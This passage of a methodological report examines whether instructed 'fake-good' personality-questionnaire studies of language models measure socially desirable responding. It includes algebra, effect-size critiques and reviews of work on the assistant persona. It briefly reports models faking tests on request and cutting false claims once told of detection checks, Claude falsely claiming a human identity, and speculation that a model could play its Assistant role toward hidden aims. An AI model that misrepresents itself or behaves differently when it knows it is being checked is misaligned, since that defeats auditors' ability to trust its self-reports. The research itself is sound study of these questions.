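Okada and colleagues anticipate some of these doubts. They say they treat questionnaire scores as "behavioral response tendencies under standardized prompts", and they do not claim that the models have humanlike inner dispositions.

This is a good reply to the charge that they credit chatbots with personalities. It does not answer the compliance objection, which concerns behavior and does not depend on any claim about inner dispositions. When the standardized prompt instructs a model to make a good impression, the researchers observe a tendency to do so on request. Their experiment does not measure the separate behavioral tendency to do so without being asked.

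The experiment is better understood as a test of how models answer under pressure. Okada and colleagues have shown that a short instruction can greatly distort a model's self-ratings, and that closely matched pairs remove most of the distortion from the scores. Both findings matter to anyone who audits models with questionnaires, though how much distortion occurs in practice would have to be measured separately.

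The researchers go further when they call the instructed shift "socially desirable responding" and introduce it alongside earlier reports of models giving idealized answers. Those earlier answers were presumed to arise without instruction, but in the fake-good condition the researchers asked the models to look good.

### Answering as the ideal applicant

Personnel psychologists have run almost the same experiment without claiming to measure a bias. They worry about job applicants who paste a personality test into a chatbot and ask it for the best answers.

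In an early study, *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, a commercial writing tool. They gave each one a job description and told it to produce the best answers for that job. They compared its answers with those of students who had also been told to fake. They used two tests, a rating test that was fairly easy to fake and a harder forced-choice test.

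Most of the models equalled or beat the students on the easy test, but most had more trouble with the harder one. GPT-4 did best, faking better on average than 99.6 percent of the students on the easy test and 91.8 percent on the harder one. In an interview for HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?*, Phillips put GPT-4 at the 85th percentile for extraversion and the 98th for conscientiousness. Those figures probably refer to the harder test, since their average is close to 91.8.

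Results from such old models are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The forced-choice result is still interesting beside Okada and colleagues' matched pairs, because GPT-4 outdid most students in a format meant to resist faking. GPT-4 had a job description, which can make one of two generally admirable statements the better choice. The tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that matched pairs produce small shifts when the instruction gives no basis for choosing between the statements, and that a model can fake them when the prompt provides one.

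Hogrefe's white paper *Faking Personality Assessment* describes further limits on what these models could do. In a later study by the same researchers, models struggled to fake integrity, which Hogrefe attributes to their training data. Tests were also harder to fake when respondents had to choose the most and least accurate from sets of whole phrases. When the researchers reset a model before each item, its answers suited the job less well. Hogrefe sells personality tests and so has an interest in the subject, but these details all concern how well a model can carry out the task.

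In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both the people and ChatGPT received a job description and an instruction to present themselves as favorably as possible.

The researchers used two methods to detect faking. An impression-management scale counted claims that were too good to be likely. On an overclaiming questionnaire, respondents rated how familiar they were with people, places or things, some of which did not exist. Claiming to know the invented ones counted as a sign of self-enhancement. The researchers also coached some respondents by telling them about these checks.

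Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than the adults. Coaching hardly changed either group's impression-management scores, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming enough that, according to Hogrefe, ChatGPT no longer differed meaningfully from the people who were faking.

The titles of both studies ask whether a computer "can" outdo people, and the experiments suit that question. An applicant who wants the job gets answers from the chatbot, much as they might get a cover letter. The chatbot's compliance is not a confound here, because the researchers want to know how well it does what the applicant asks. The human participants were also told to fake, so the studies compare how well people and chatbots can fake when instructed to.

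Even with the detection checks, these experiments do not test for desirability bias. If a model claimed implausible virtues or knowledge of invented people without being told to impress, that would be some evidence of such a bias. But ChatGPT made these claims after Robie and colleagues told it to look as good as possible, and it made fewer false claims of knowledge once the prompt revealed that someone might be checking.

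## What the difference between two instructed scores can reveal

To find a model's desirability bias, a researcher would compare its uninstructed self-description with its behavior, but an instructed faking study measures neither. The algebra below, which is original to this report, shows that a researcher can learn very little about the bias from the difference between an honest score and a faked one.

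### Two differences with no term in common

Take a single trait, scored so that higher is more desirable, and five scores that one model could have on it:

- *T*, the score that fits the model's behavior
- *D*, its score in the uninstructed condition
- *H*, its score in the honest condition
- *F*, its score in the fake-good condition
- *M*, the most desirable score it can give

Some researchers doubt that a language model has a *T* at all. Suppose that it does, since this is the assumption most favorable to instructed faking studies. Then

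$$\text{bias} = D - T, \qquad \text{instructed shift} = F - H.$$

The two expressions have no term in common, so only further assumptions can connect them. One is that the model knows what people admire and complies fully, which gives *F* = *M*. Another concerns the honesty instruction. Suppose it removes a share *k* of the bias, so that *k* = 1 means all of it and *k* = 0 means none. Then *H* = *D* − *k*(*D* − *T*), and

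$$F - H = (M - T) - (1 - k)(D - T).$$

The first bracket is the distance from an accurate self-description to the top of the scale, which does not depend on bias. Bias enters only through the second part, where it is subtracted. A more biased model therefore has a smaller shift, or the same shift if the honesty instruction works perfectly.

Suppose two models answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and both have a *T* of 3.0 and an *M* of 4.8. *M* is a little below 5 because the most extreme answer does not always look best. Model A describes itself accurately, with a *D* of 3.0. Model B has a *D* of 4.6.

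| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (*D* − *T*) | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Shift if the honesty instruction removes all bias | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shift if it removes half | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Shift if it does nothing | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the honesty instruction works, both models score 3.0 under it and 4.8 when told to fake, so the study can't distinguish them. If the instruction has no effect, model B, which inflates its scores by default, rises only from 4.6 to 4.8. Model A still rises from 3.0 to 4.8, so model B looks one-ninth as biased even though model A is the one that doesn't inflate its scores.

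The shift varies with bias in the last two rows, but working out the bias from the shift would require knowing *M*, *k* and *T*. A researcher who knew *T* could find the bias without the fake-good condition, by giving the questionnaire with no instruction and subtracting *T* from the score.

A larger bias produces a larger shift only if *k* is greater than 1, that is, if the honesty instruction overcorrects. With a *k* of 1.5, model B's honest score would drop to 2.2 and its shift would be 2.6. This could happen, since a model told to be honest might answer as a modest person would. The shift would then rank the two models correctly, but only because the overcorrection happened to grow with the bias.

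Partial compliance makes the shift even harder to interpret. If model A moved only halfway from its honest score to the top of the scale, its shift would be 0.9. A reader who saw a small shift could not tell whether the model had only partly followed the instruction to fake or had already inflated its score when told to answer honestly.

Okada and colleagues deliberately use each persona's assigned traits as their baseline instead of an uninstructed default, which seems to supply the missing *T*. But they check the answers against those traits with a correlation, which doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. The correlation would be the same even if all 50 personas scored a full point too high on conscientiousness in the honest condition.

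Researchers could not subtract the assigned trait from the estimated one either without first putting both on a common scale. The scoring model's zero is near the average of all the questionnaires it scores, honest and faked together, while the zero of the assigned traits is the average persona.

### Room at the top of the scale

Model B's shift of 0.2 is a ceiling effect, in which a score that starts near the top of a scale cannot rise much. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* when they measured how far prompts could move six models along 32 dimensions, from agreeableness to political views. They gave a model a list of principles to follow, such as the importance of keeping organized and clean, and then asked whether it would say other statements about the same trait.

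They distinguish two reasons why a model's score might not move. Its baseline may already be close to the end of the scale, or the model may resist steering even though there is room. They call the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale the model's steering capacity. Some models had very little of it. For example, Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, was already almost at one end of the openness scale before any steering.

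The index divides the movement by the length of the whole scale, so a model that starts nine tenths of the way up can gain at most about 0.1 but lose about 0.9. Models generally moved further down than up. After a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward on average. A downward move does not always make a model look worse, because the dimensions include psychopathy. But for traits on which models already score high, the ceiling alone would produce a difference of this kind.

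An obvious repair is to divide the shift by the room that was left:

$$c = \frac{F - H}{M - H}.$$

This ratio is 1.8/1.8 for model A and, if the honesty instruction does nothing, 0.2/0.2 for model B, so both models score 1. The repair removes the ceiling effect, but the ratio now measures compliance instead of bias. It gives the share of the available distance that the model covered when told to. The measure is also fragile near the top of the scale. If model B's fake-good score were 4.7 instead of 4.8, its compliance would appear to fall by half.

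Okada and colleagues score responses with item response theory, which reduces the ceiling effect but does not eliminate it. When a persona gives the best possible answer to every statement, its answers do not show how much further it would have gone on a longer scale. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumption that most respondents are near the average.

### How uniform obedience enlarges the effect size

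Okada and colleagues convert the shift into a paired effect size, which divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. It therefore rises when the personas react more alike, even if the average shift stays the same.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, illustrates the problem with invented ratings of two movies, which average 8.7 and 7.7. This one-point gap gives an effect size of 1.13 if different people rated each movie, and 1.50 if the same ten people rated both. The paired effect size is larger because people who liked one movie tended to like the other, so the differences between their two ratings were fairly uniform. For most purposes, Lakens recommends dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, and reserving the paired effect size for calculating how many participants a study needs.

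*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* defends the paired version as a signal-to-noise measure that is entirely appropriate for paired data. That seems right for measuring how reliably a treatment changes people, but less so for measuring how far a model's answers move.

The effect size also depends on the researcher's choice of personas. Suppose a model follows the faking instruction perfectly and gives every persona a 4.8. Three personas with honest scores of 2, 3 and 4 then shift by 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8, which gives an effect size of 1.8. Three personas with honest scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 also shift by 1.8 on average, but the effect size is 18. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how much the personas' honest scores vary.

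Comparisons with humans have the same problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models as stand-ins for research participants, lists several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's and warns that this affects standardized effect sizes. An instruction can also make answers more alike. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues found that 50 models disagreed with one another less when told to answer as a typical human would than when the prompt left the respondent's identity open. This finding concerns variation between models, not between personas, but it is still a reason to report the average shift in scale points next to any effect size.

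### One target among many

The equation *F* = *M* treats "make a good impression" as an order to reach a certain point on the scale. This fits language models better than people, who find some characters much easier to play than others. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) told 12 models to take on personalities that had no particular connection to looking good. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

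The researchers collected 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a Big Five trait, such as "talkative" and "silent" for extraversion. They could ask for any of nine levels of a trait by adding words like "a bit" or "extremely". The models then filled in a 300-statement questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

For 11 of the 12 models, the level requested in the prompt and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that a higher requested level always produced a higher score. Scores at the lowest and highest levels could differ by at most 4.00 points. The difference was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and averaged at least 3.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Small models had much smaller differences, such as an average of 0.78 points for Mistral 7B Instruct.

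The changes were also fairly specific to the assigned trait. When the researchers changed other traits in one of the mid-sized models, its openness scores stayed near 3.00. The assigned levels even affected social media posts that four of the models wrote, so the effect went beyond questionnaire scores.

In a harder experiment, the researchers set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low, which gives 32 possible profiles. One has every trait at its attractive end, which is what a fake-good instruction produces. Another has every trait at the opposite end, and the remaining 30 are mixtures, such as high conscientiousness and neuroticism with low extraversion. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

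These models are old, and newer ones are probably no worse at playing a part. Because the models are this flexible, reaching the fake-good profile when instructed is not in itself evidence of a tendency to self-flattery. The prompt "present yourself in the best possible light" differs from a list of adjectives mainly in that the model has to work out which adjectives apply. Evidence of self-flattery would require something more, most obviously that the model reaches this profile more readily than the other 31.

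### Conditions that would help

The cheapest improvement is an uninstructed condition. It provides *D*, and with it a difference that does contain the bias:

$$D - H = k\,(D - T).$$

For model B, *D* − *H* would be 1.6 if the honesty instruction works and 0 if it doesn't. If the instruction does not overcorrect, *D* − *H* is never larger than the true bias, so a clearly positive value would be evidence of bias. A value of zero would be ambiguous, since the model could be unbiased or might not have followed the honesty instruction. Okada and colleagues point out that their method could also be applied when a model drifts towards desirable answers without being prompted to fake. Comparing those answers with answers from the honest condition would address desirability bias much more directly than their fake-good condition does.

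Uninstructed scores alone do not measure bias. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between the models' scores. A model's position on that dimension was related to how socially desirable its answers were, but also to how readily it claimed inner experiences. A model that denies having feelings will disagree with "Worry about things" and so get a desirable score for calmness, even if its answers are not biased toward looking good.

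Orders in other directions would help with compliance. Suppose a prompt asks for a target score *G*, and the model covers a share *c* of the distance from its uninstructed score to that target. Its answer is then

$$S_G = cG + (1 - c)D.$$

With *c* = 0.8, the two models from the worked example would respond as follows to equally explicit orders to look bad, average and good.

| Order | Target | Model A (*D* = 3.0) | Model B (*D* = 4.6) |
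|---|---|---|---|
| Look as bad as possible | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| Look average | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| Look as good as possible | 4.8 | 4.44 | 4.76 |

Model A misses the two extreme targets by the same amount, 0.36. Model B misses the bad target by 0.68 and the good one by only 0.04, and it overshoots the neutral one. These misses show that model B leans towards flattering answers. Its raw shifts would misleadingly suggest the opposite, because it moves down by 2.72 points and up by only 0.16.

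Results from Serapio-García and colleagues provide a rough illustration. Flan-PaLM 8B, a small model, had a median agreeableness score of 2.37 when they asked for the lowest level and 4.12 when they asked for the highest. If the targets were 1 and 5, the low score missed its target by 1.37 and the high score by 0.88. Assuming that the model complied equally in both directions, the formula gives a *c* of about 0.44 and a *D* of about 3.4, slightly to the agreeable side of the midpoint. Both estimates depend heavily on that assumption, which an uninstructed condition would test.

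If *c* is 1, every answer equals its target and the lean disappears from the table. Strong instructions to highly compliant models are therefore the least informative, which is a reason to vary the strength of the instruction. Miehling and colleagues did this by increasing the number of steering statements. More statements generally moved the models further, though not always, and the more advanced models levelled off sooner, probably because they could infer the intended behaviour from fewer statements. With current models, a lean may show only when the instruction is very weak.

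### A working example from moral choices

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, but for moral choices rather than self-descriptions. In one test, a model chooses which of two groups of people to save, with no hint, with a hint favoring one group, and with the same hint favoring the other. One hint says that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor the group in question.

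The hints changed how often models chose a group by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the test without a hint changed it by about 1. In 44 percent of the cases where a model had shown no detectable preference beforehand, hints shifted its choices significantly more in one direction than the other. On a test of social stereotypes, the figure was 39 percent.

These results support the method by showing that opposed instructions can uncover something that a baseline score misses. They give less support to the simple formula, which implies that lopsided responses come from a lopsided baseline. Blandfort and colleagues found that the strength of the baseline preference accounted for at most 17 percent of the asymmetry. The direction of the relationship also varied. Models were easier to push away from their existing preference on the stereotype test, but easier to push further towards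 it on the test about saving lives.

On the test about saving lives, nearly 18 percent of the significant effects went against the hint, which would require a negative *c* in the formula. Self-descriptions may behave more regularly than choices about whom to rescue, but we shouldn't assume they do.

### What lopsided obedience would mean

The best defense of instructed faking starts from an asymmetry between the two instructed scores. A model that is only following instructions should follow an instruction to look good no more fully than an equally clear instruction to look bad. If it consistently follows the first more fully, even after allowing for its starting score and the room it had to move in each direction, then something besides compliance must be shifting its answers towards the desirable end. It would be reasonable to call this a tendency to self-flattery, and that inference would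 be much better than one based on the instructed shift alone.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, many of which involve being unpleasant. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models could play fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains. Their performances got steadily worse as the characters became less moral, and traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative" were the hardest to portray. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly. Such a model would also fall short when told to look as bad as possible on a questionnaire, but the cause could be a general reluctance to produce nasty material, unrelated to how it presents itself.

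Refusals can also distort the data less visibly. Popa and colleagues found that under some explicit orders to look bad, 37 to 61 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were omitted by the model or filtered out, yet the remaining answers showed some of the largest shifts of any model. GPT-4.1 would therefore appear to be one of the most obedient models in the study if refusals were left out, but one of the least if they were counted as failures to comply.

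Floor effects, the counterpart of ceiling effects at the bottom of a scale, also cause asymmetry. Popa and colleagues measured psychopathy among other traits, and several models scored close to zero before they were given any reason to look good. Those models' scores could rise a long way but hardly fall, whatever the models' inclinations. Dividing each change in score by the room available for it would help in principle, but this correction is least reliable when the room is smallest.

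Researchers could separate self-flattery from the effects of refusal training by including harmless flaws. Safety training is likely to discourage a model from describing itself as cruel, much more than from saying that it puts off chores, worries a lot or is dull at parties. If the asymmetry persisted for harmless flaws, it would be harder to attribute to refusals.

Researchers could ask the model to fill in the questionnaire about an invented colleague, with the same instructions to make the colleague look good or bad. If the model is as reluctant to call the colleague lazy as to call itself lazy, the reluctance has nothing to do with self-presentation. If it readily criticizes the colleague but resists criticizing itself, self-flattery becomes a much more plausible explanation.

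## Whether the honest condition is a neutral baseline

The baseline objection is that a model told to be honest may only be playing another role. The wording of researchers' baseline prompts helps us judge whether it is.

### What the baseline prompts ask for

Okada and colleagues first tell the model "YOU ARE THE RESPONDENT", describe an invented person, and order it to answer "AS THIS PERSON would". They then ask it to be honest, so the honesty instruction applies to that person and not to the model.

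The assigned role and the honesty instruction can conflict. A thoroughly disagreeable person might lie on a questionnaire, and a model that stayed strictly in character would then have to lie too. The honesty instruction forbids this, so the model has to play a candid version of the person. The fake-good prompt is ambiguous. The model could answer as this person would when trying to impress, perhaps clumsily, or it could ignore the person and pick the most attractive answers.

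Popa and colleagues neither assign a persona nor ask for honesty in their baseline. They tell the model that its answers "are private and will not be judged, scored, or shared" and that there are no right or wrong answers. They call this a neutral framing without incentives. In effect, they ask the default assistant to answer as if in an anonymous survey. Researchers give people this kind of assurance to remove a reason for making themselves look good, so the baseline tries to counteract desirability bias rather than leaving it alone. The assurance was also untrue, since Popa and colleagues scored about 3,000 answers from each model under it.

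If such an assurance works, it makes the effect of a fake-good prompt look larger and the effect of a fake-bad prompt look smaller. Popa and colleagues measure undesirable traits, such as narcissism, by the percentage of answers that express the trait. Suppose a model would give narcissistic answers 20 percent of the time with no framing, 10 percent under a fake-good prompt and 40 percent under a fake-bad one. The rate falls by 10 points under the first prompt and rises by 20 under the second. If the promise of privacy raises the baseline to 25 percent, both changes are 15 points. The model would then look equally responsive to the two prompts, although its answers to them are the same as before.

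Neither study has an uninstructed condition, so neither can show how much its baseline wording affected the answers. Popa and colleagues defend using a single wording by citing earlier tests of the same questionnaire, in which paraphrasing the prompt made little difference. Those tests are reassuring about small changes of phrasing, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adding a promise of privacy, which changes the prompt's meaning.

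### Honest scores in people

Human baselines can shift too. In *Details Matter* (Havan and Kohút, 2023), 363 Slovak adults filled in a Big Five questionnaire twice, rating statements from 1 to 5. In one round, they were told that there were no right or wrong answers and asked to try to answer honestly. In the other, they imagined that their answers would affect whether they were selected for a job they wanted. About half did the honest round first.

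| Trait | Honest round first: honest score | Honest round first: job score | Job round first: honest score | Job round first: job score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.52 | 4.11 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Neuroticism | 3.03 | 2.35 | 2.80 | 2.71 |

People who had just imagined applying for a job gave more flattering "honest" answers on these three traits. The two groups' honest scores did not clearly differ on agreeableness or openness.

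The apparent amount of faking depended heavily on the order of the two instructions. Conscientiousness rose by 0.59 points in the group that answered honestly first, but by only 0.02 in the group that answered for the job first. When only first-round answers are compared, the second group's job scores are 0.18 points higher than the first group's honest scores. All three figures come from the same questionnaire and the same two instructions.

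One explanation, based on Orne's remark about repeated tests, is that people who have just answered honestly can see that the second instruction calls for different answers, and they may exaggerate the contrast. But the order effect was reversed in Hu and Connelly's data on real applicants, where the rise was larger when the application came first. Researchers therefore can't correct for order with a standard adjustment.

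Okada and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their requests is a single message with one instruction, so a model answering honestly has no record of having faked. This is an advantage over studies of people, who can't forget the first round. The honesty instruction is still not neutral, though it is easy to treat it as if it were. Havan and Kohút, for example, label the honest condition "neutral instruction" in one of their results tables, although they had asked people to be honest.

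### Three meanings of "honest"

For a language model, "honest" can mean at least three things.

| An honest answer is | It should match | A researcher can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| faithful to an assigned character | the description in the prompt | the description |
| faithful to the default assistant character | the persona that the developers trained | the model's answers and conversation when nobody assigns a role |
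| accurate about the model's own behavior | what the model does | measurements of what it does |

Suppose a prompt describes a very disorganized accountant. A rating of 2 for the chores statement would describe her accurately. With no accountant in the prompt, the same model might answer 6, because its developers trained it to speak as a diligent assistant. If the model often leaves the tedious parts of real programming work unfinished, a fair observer would give it a 3. Each rating is honest about either the accountant, the assistant the model was trained to speak as, or the model's actual behavior, and wrong about the other two.

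Okada and colleagues' instruction calls for answers that are true to an assigned character. Popa and colleagues' baseline leaves the model in its default character, but their questions describe situations and offer possible reactions, which invites the model to predict its own behavior. A measure of desirability bias needs a true score, which only accuracy about behavior would supply. That accuracy is also the hardest kind to get by asking. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found an average correlation of 0.04 between models' direct reports about their behavior and the behavior itself.

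### The assistant as a character

The idea that a chatbot always answers in a role owes much to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model has no authentic voice underneath its characters, so that "it is role-play all the way down".

"Role play with large language models" compares a language model with a person playing twenty questions. The person picks an object and then answers truthfully about it, but the model need not pick one. It can produce each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A personality questionnaire might work the same way. Each answer would narrow down the kind of character who is speaking, but the model would have no settled personality to report honestly.

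On this account, a model can still give true answers. For example, a model playing a knowledgeable assistant will name Paris as the capital of France because such an assistant would. But staying in character helps less with answering truthfully when the question is about the character itself.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have been trained only to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic extend the idea to chat models. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's many characters. Chat training selects and refines that character. On this view, people who chat with Claude are mostly talking to the character.

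Part of their evidence is that models describe themselves in ways that developers had no reason to teach. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The short, general-audience version of Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them their snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer with a red tie. Nobody had told Claude to make a good impression or pretend to be human, but it gave a false description of itself that would have made sense from a human shopkeeper.

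Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and the baseline objection depends partly on the answer. If the language model only simulates the Assistant, there is no truer self-description behind the Assistant's. If the language model plays the Assistant to further its own aims, an answer could be in character and still leave out what matters most. A questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities, since the Assistant would give the same ratings in both cases.

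### Finding the default assistant inside the network

Researchers can locate something like the default character in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to compare the default assistant with 275 other roles in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

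For each role, the researchers wrote five prompts assigning it and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, for 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as itself, with either no role prompt or a simple one such as "Respond as yourself". They then subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the default answers to get a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis.

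The axis closely matched the main way the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the very end of the consultants' side.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, the assistant's end included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", while the opposite end included "flippant" and "bitter". A model that answers faithfully as its default character is therefore likely to produce a fairly attractive profile, even without being told to make a good impression.

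The researchers also tested whether the axis affects how a model describes itself by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under the same steering, but told it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent nonhuman identities, and Llama invented both human and nonhuman ones.

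In another experiment, closer to a personality test, the researchers had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete the phrase "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant character made both models list more agreeable traits, such as being kind or helpful. It also made Gemma's descriptions less anxious but less outgoing, and Llama's less creative and curious. A fake-good instruction raises extraversion and openness, so the assistant character only partly matches the fake-good profile.

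The default is also easy to disturb. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis when users asked for code or editing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. A personality questionnaire resembles both kinds of conversation because it is a tightly defined task about the respondent. Researchers using open models could record the model's position on the axis as it answers to check which kind the questionnaire resembles more.

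The language of the prompt also matters. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Spanish was the closest to English, at 0.911, and Swahili the furthest, at 0.378. Two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation explains only a little of the difference.

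Because the axis is a difference between two averages, it could vary across languages just because the model plays roles such as bard or ghost differently in Swahili. But the model's default state also varied, and in languages with less text on the web it generally lay further from the helpful end of the English axis. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no human had checked, and they measured activations, not questionnaire answers. Still, researchers who translate an honesty instruction and compare scores across languages should not assume that the same character is answering in each one.

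### Asking for a plain answer

If an honesty instruction only removed politeness, different ways of asking for candor should produce the same answer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tested something close to this by asking a small chat model, OLMo 2 1B, about consciousness 25 times with each wording.

When asked only "Are you conscious?", the model denied being conscious 23 times. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied it 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times out of 25, with details such as a jog through a park.

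The answer a model gives when told to ignore its guidelines is not necessarily its honest one. That prompt implies that the guidelines have been suppressing something, and a compliant model may produce a confession to match. The request for a one-word answer has no such implication, and it still changed about a third of the answers. The answer given when the model was told to ignore its guidelines also depended on training. After the model had learned from example conversations, but before it had learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, the prompt to ignore its guidelines produced only 3 claims of consciousness in 25.

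Šekrst discusses a related experiment in which Berg and colleagues intervened inside models instead of changing the prompt. When they suppressed internal features linked to deception, the models claimed to have experiences almost every time. Šekrst suggests that the models may be drawing on the way people describe themselves in the training text, without representing this as a performance. If so, suppressing these features would not make the claims any truer, even though the result could be read as the models becoming more honest.

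Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim. This is convincing for consciousness, because developers deliberately train models to respond to that subject in a certain way. It may apply less to chores and parties. Also, a model with about a billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

Larger models show a similar dependence when they answer ordinary questionnaire items. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had 41 models answer the same items as themselves and as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim distress averaged 0.19 agreement with statements of distress as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. The quarter most willing to claim distress averaged 0.54 and 0.58. The gap between the two groups was 0.35 when the models answered as themselves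 and 0.11 when they answered as a typical person.

A third framing asked the models to answer about any internal states of their own that served the same function as the human ones. This seems a more accurate way to ask a machine about itself, and it changed which models scored high and low. Scores under this framing correlated with the scores the models gave when answering as themselves at only 0.60 for distress and 0.43 for warmth and a sense of meaning. Both framings ask for a truthful self-description, and a researcher could reasonably have chosen either as the baseline.

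Training can create the reluctance to claim distress. On a scale covering distress, loss of control and other unflattering claims, one Qwen model scored 0.47 before chat training and 0.08 afterwards. Some of the drop may reflect a change of format, because models without chat training can't take the questionnaire as a conversation. But by the end of training, the model attributed such states to a simulated person much more readily than to itself, which it had not done before.

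Plisiecki and colleagues describe this as socially desirable responding "by proxy", in which the people who prepare the training data manage the impression. That would be close to ordinary desirability bias, since nobody tells the model to look good when it answers. It might also not be bias, because a model that denies feeling distress may be right. Either way, the shift between the honest and faking conditions would not measure it, because the low distress score is already in the baseline.

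### The character that users meet

One reply to the baseline objection is that the default persona deserves study even if it is a role. Most users interact with that persona rather than an assigned one, such as a disorganized accountant, and how it describes itself may affect how far they trust it.

The default persona is also more stable than the twenty-questions comparison suggests. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave the same items to the same models eight months later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. Single answers still vary, but averages over many items reliably distinguish one model from another. Chat training pushes models in a common direction. In 62 of 67 comparisons, the model described itself as warmer and more absorbed in life after this training than before it, though the change of format may have contributed here too.

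On this reply, researchers can still make claims about self-presentation. They can report that one assistant describes itself as calmer than another, or that a new version describes itself as warmer than the last, without settling whether there is a self behind the description. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend their questionnaire for auditing self-presentation. Such claims need a prompt that leaves the default persona in place, ideally one without instructions, and they hold only for the language and setting of the test.

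The reply does not show that the default persona's answers are accurate, so it doesn't make a flattering self-description evidence of bias. It also does little to defend studies that assign personas, because their prompts replace the persona that users meet.

### Characters with an answer key

Okada and colleagues could reply that an invented respondent has a known personality, and that they checked the honest answers against it. Without that check, a questionnaire format could appear to resist faking only because it pushed every score towards the average.

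When the prompt specifies a personality, the honest condition can still test how closely a model keeps to it. Companies deploy models as tutors, mental-health chatbots and characters in games, and they need to know whether pressure to impress would override the personality they specified. The specified personality is the right baseline for this test, whether or not the model has a personality of its own. The instructed shift then measures how far an instruction can move a character from its description.

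Assigned personas could provide evidence of desirability bias in their honest answers, though not in the shift produced by instructions to fake. Okada and colleagues warn that safety training may partly override an assigned profile even without such instructions. If so, unpleasant personas should seem slightly too pleasant when answering honestly. The correlation with the answer key would not reveal this bias if it raised every persona's scores by the same amount.

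A simple control would show whether speaking in the first person raises the ratings. The researcher could give the model the description of the accountant and ask it to rate how accurately the chores statement describes her, then have it answer the same statement as the accountant, using the same scale and with no instruction about honesty or impressions. If the model rates her a 2 in the third person and a 3 when speaking as her, and similar gaps appear across many personas and statements, the extra points come from speaking in the first person.

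## Models given a motive but no order to fake

An experimenter can describe a situation in which faking would be advantageous, without ordering the model to fake. If the model then gives more flattering answers, obedience is a less obvious explanation, because nobody asked for flattery. Popa and colleagues tested seven chat models this way. In another version, they openly ordered the models to look bad, so the effects of a motive and an order can be compared.

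### Questions that ask for advice

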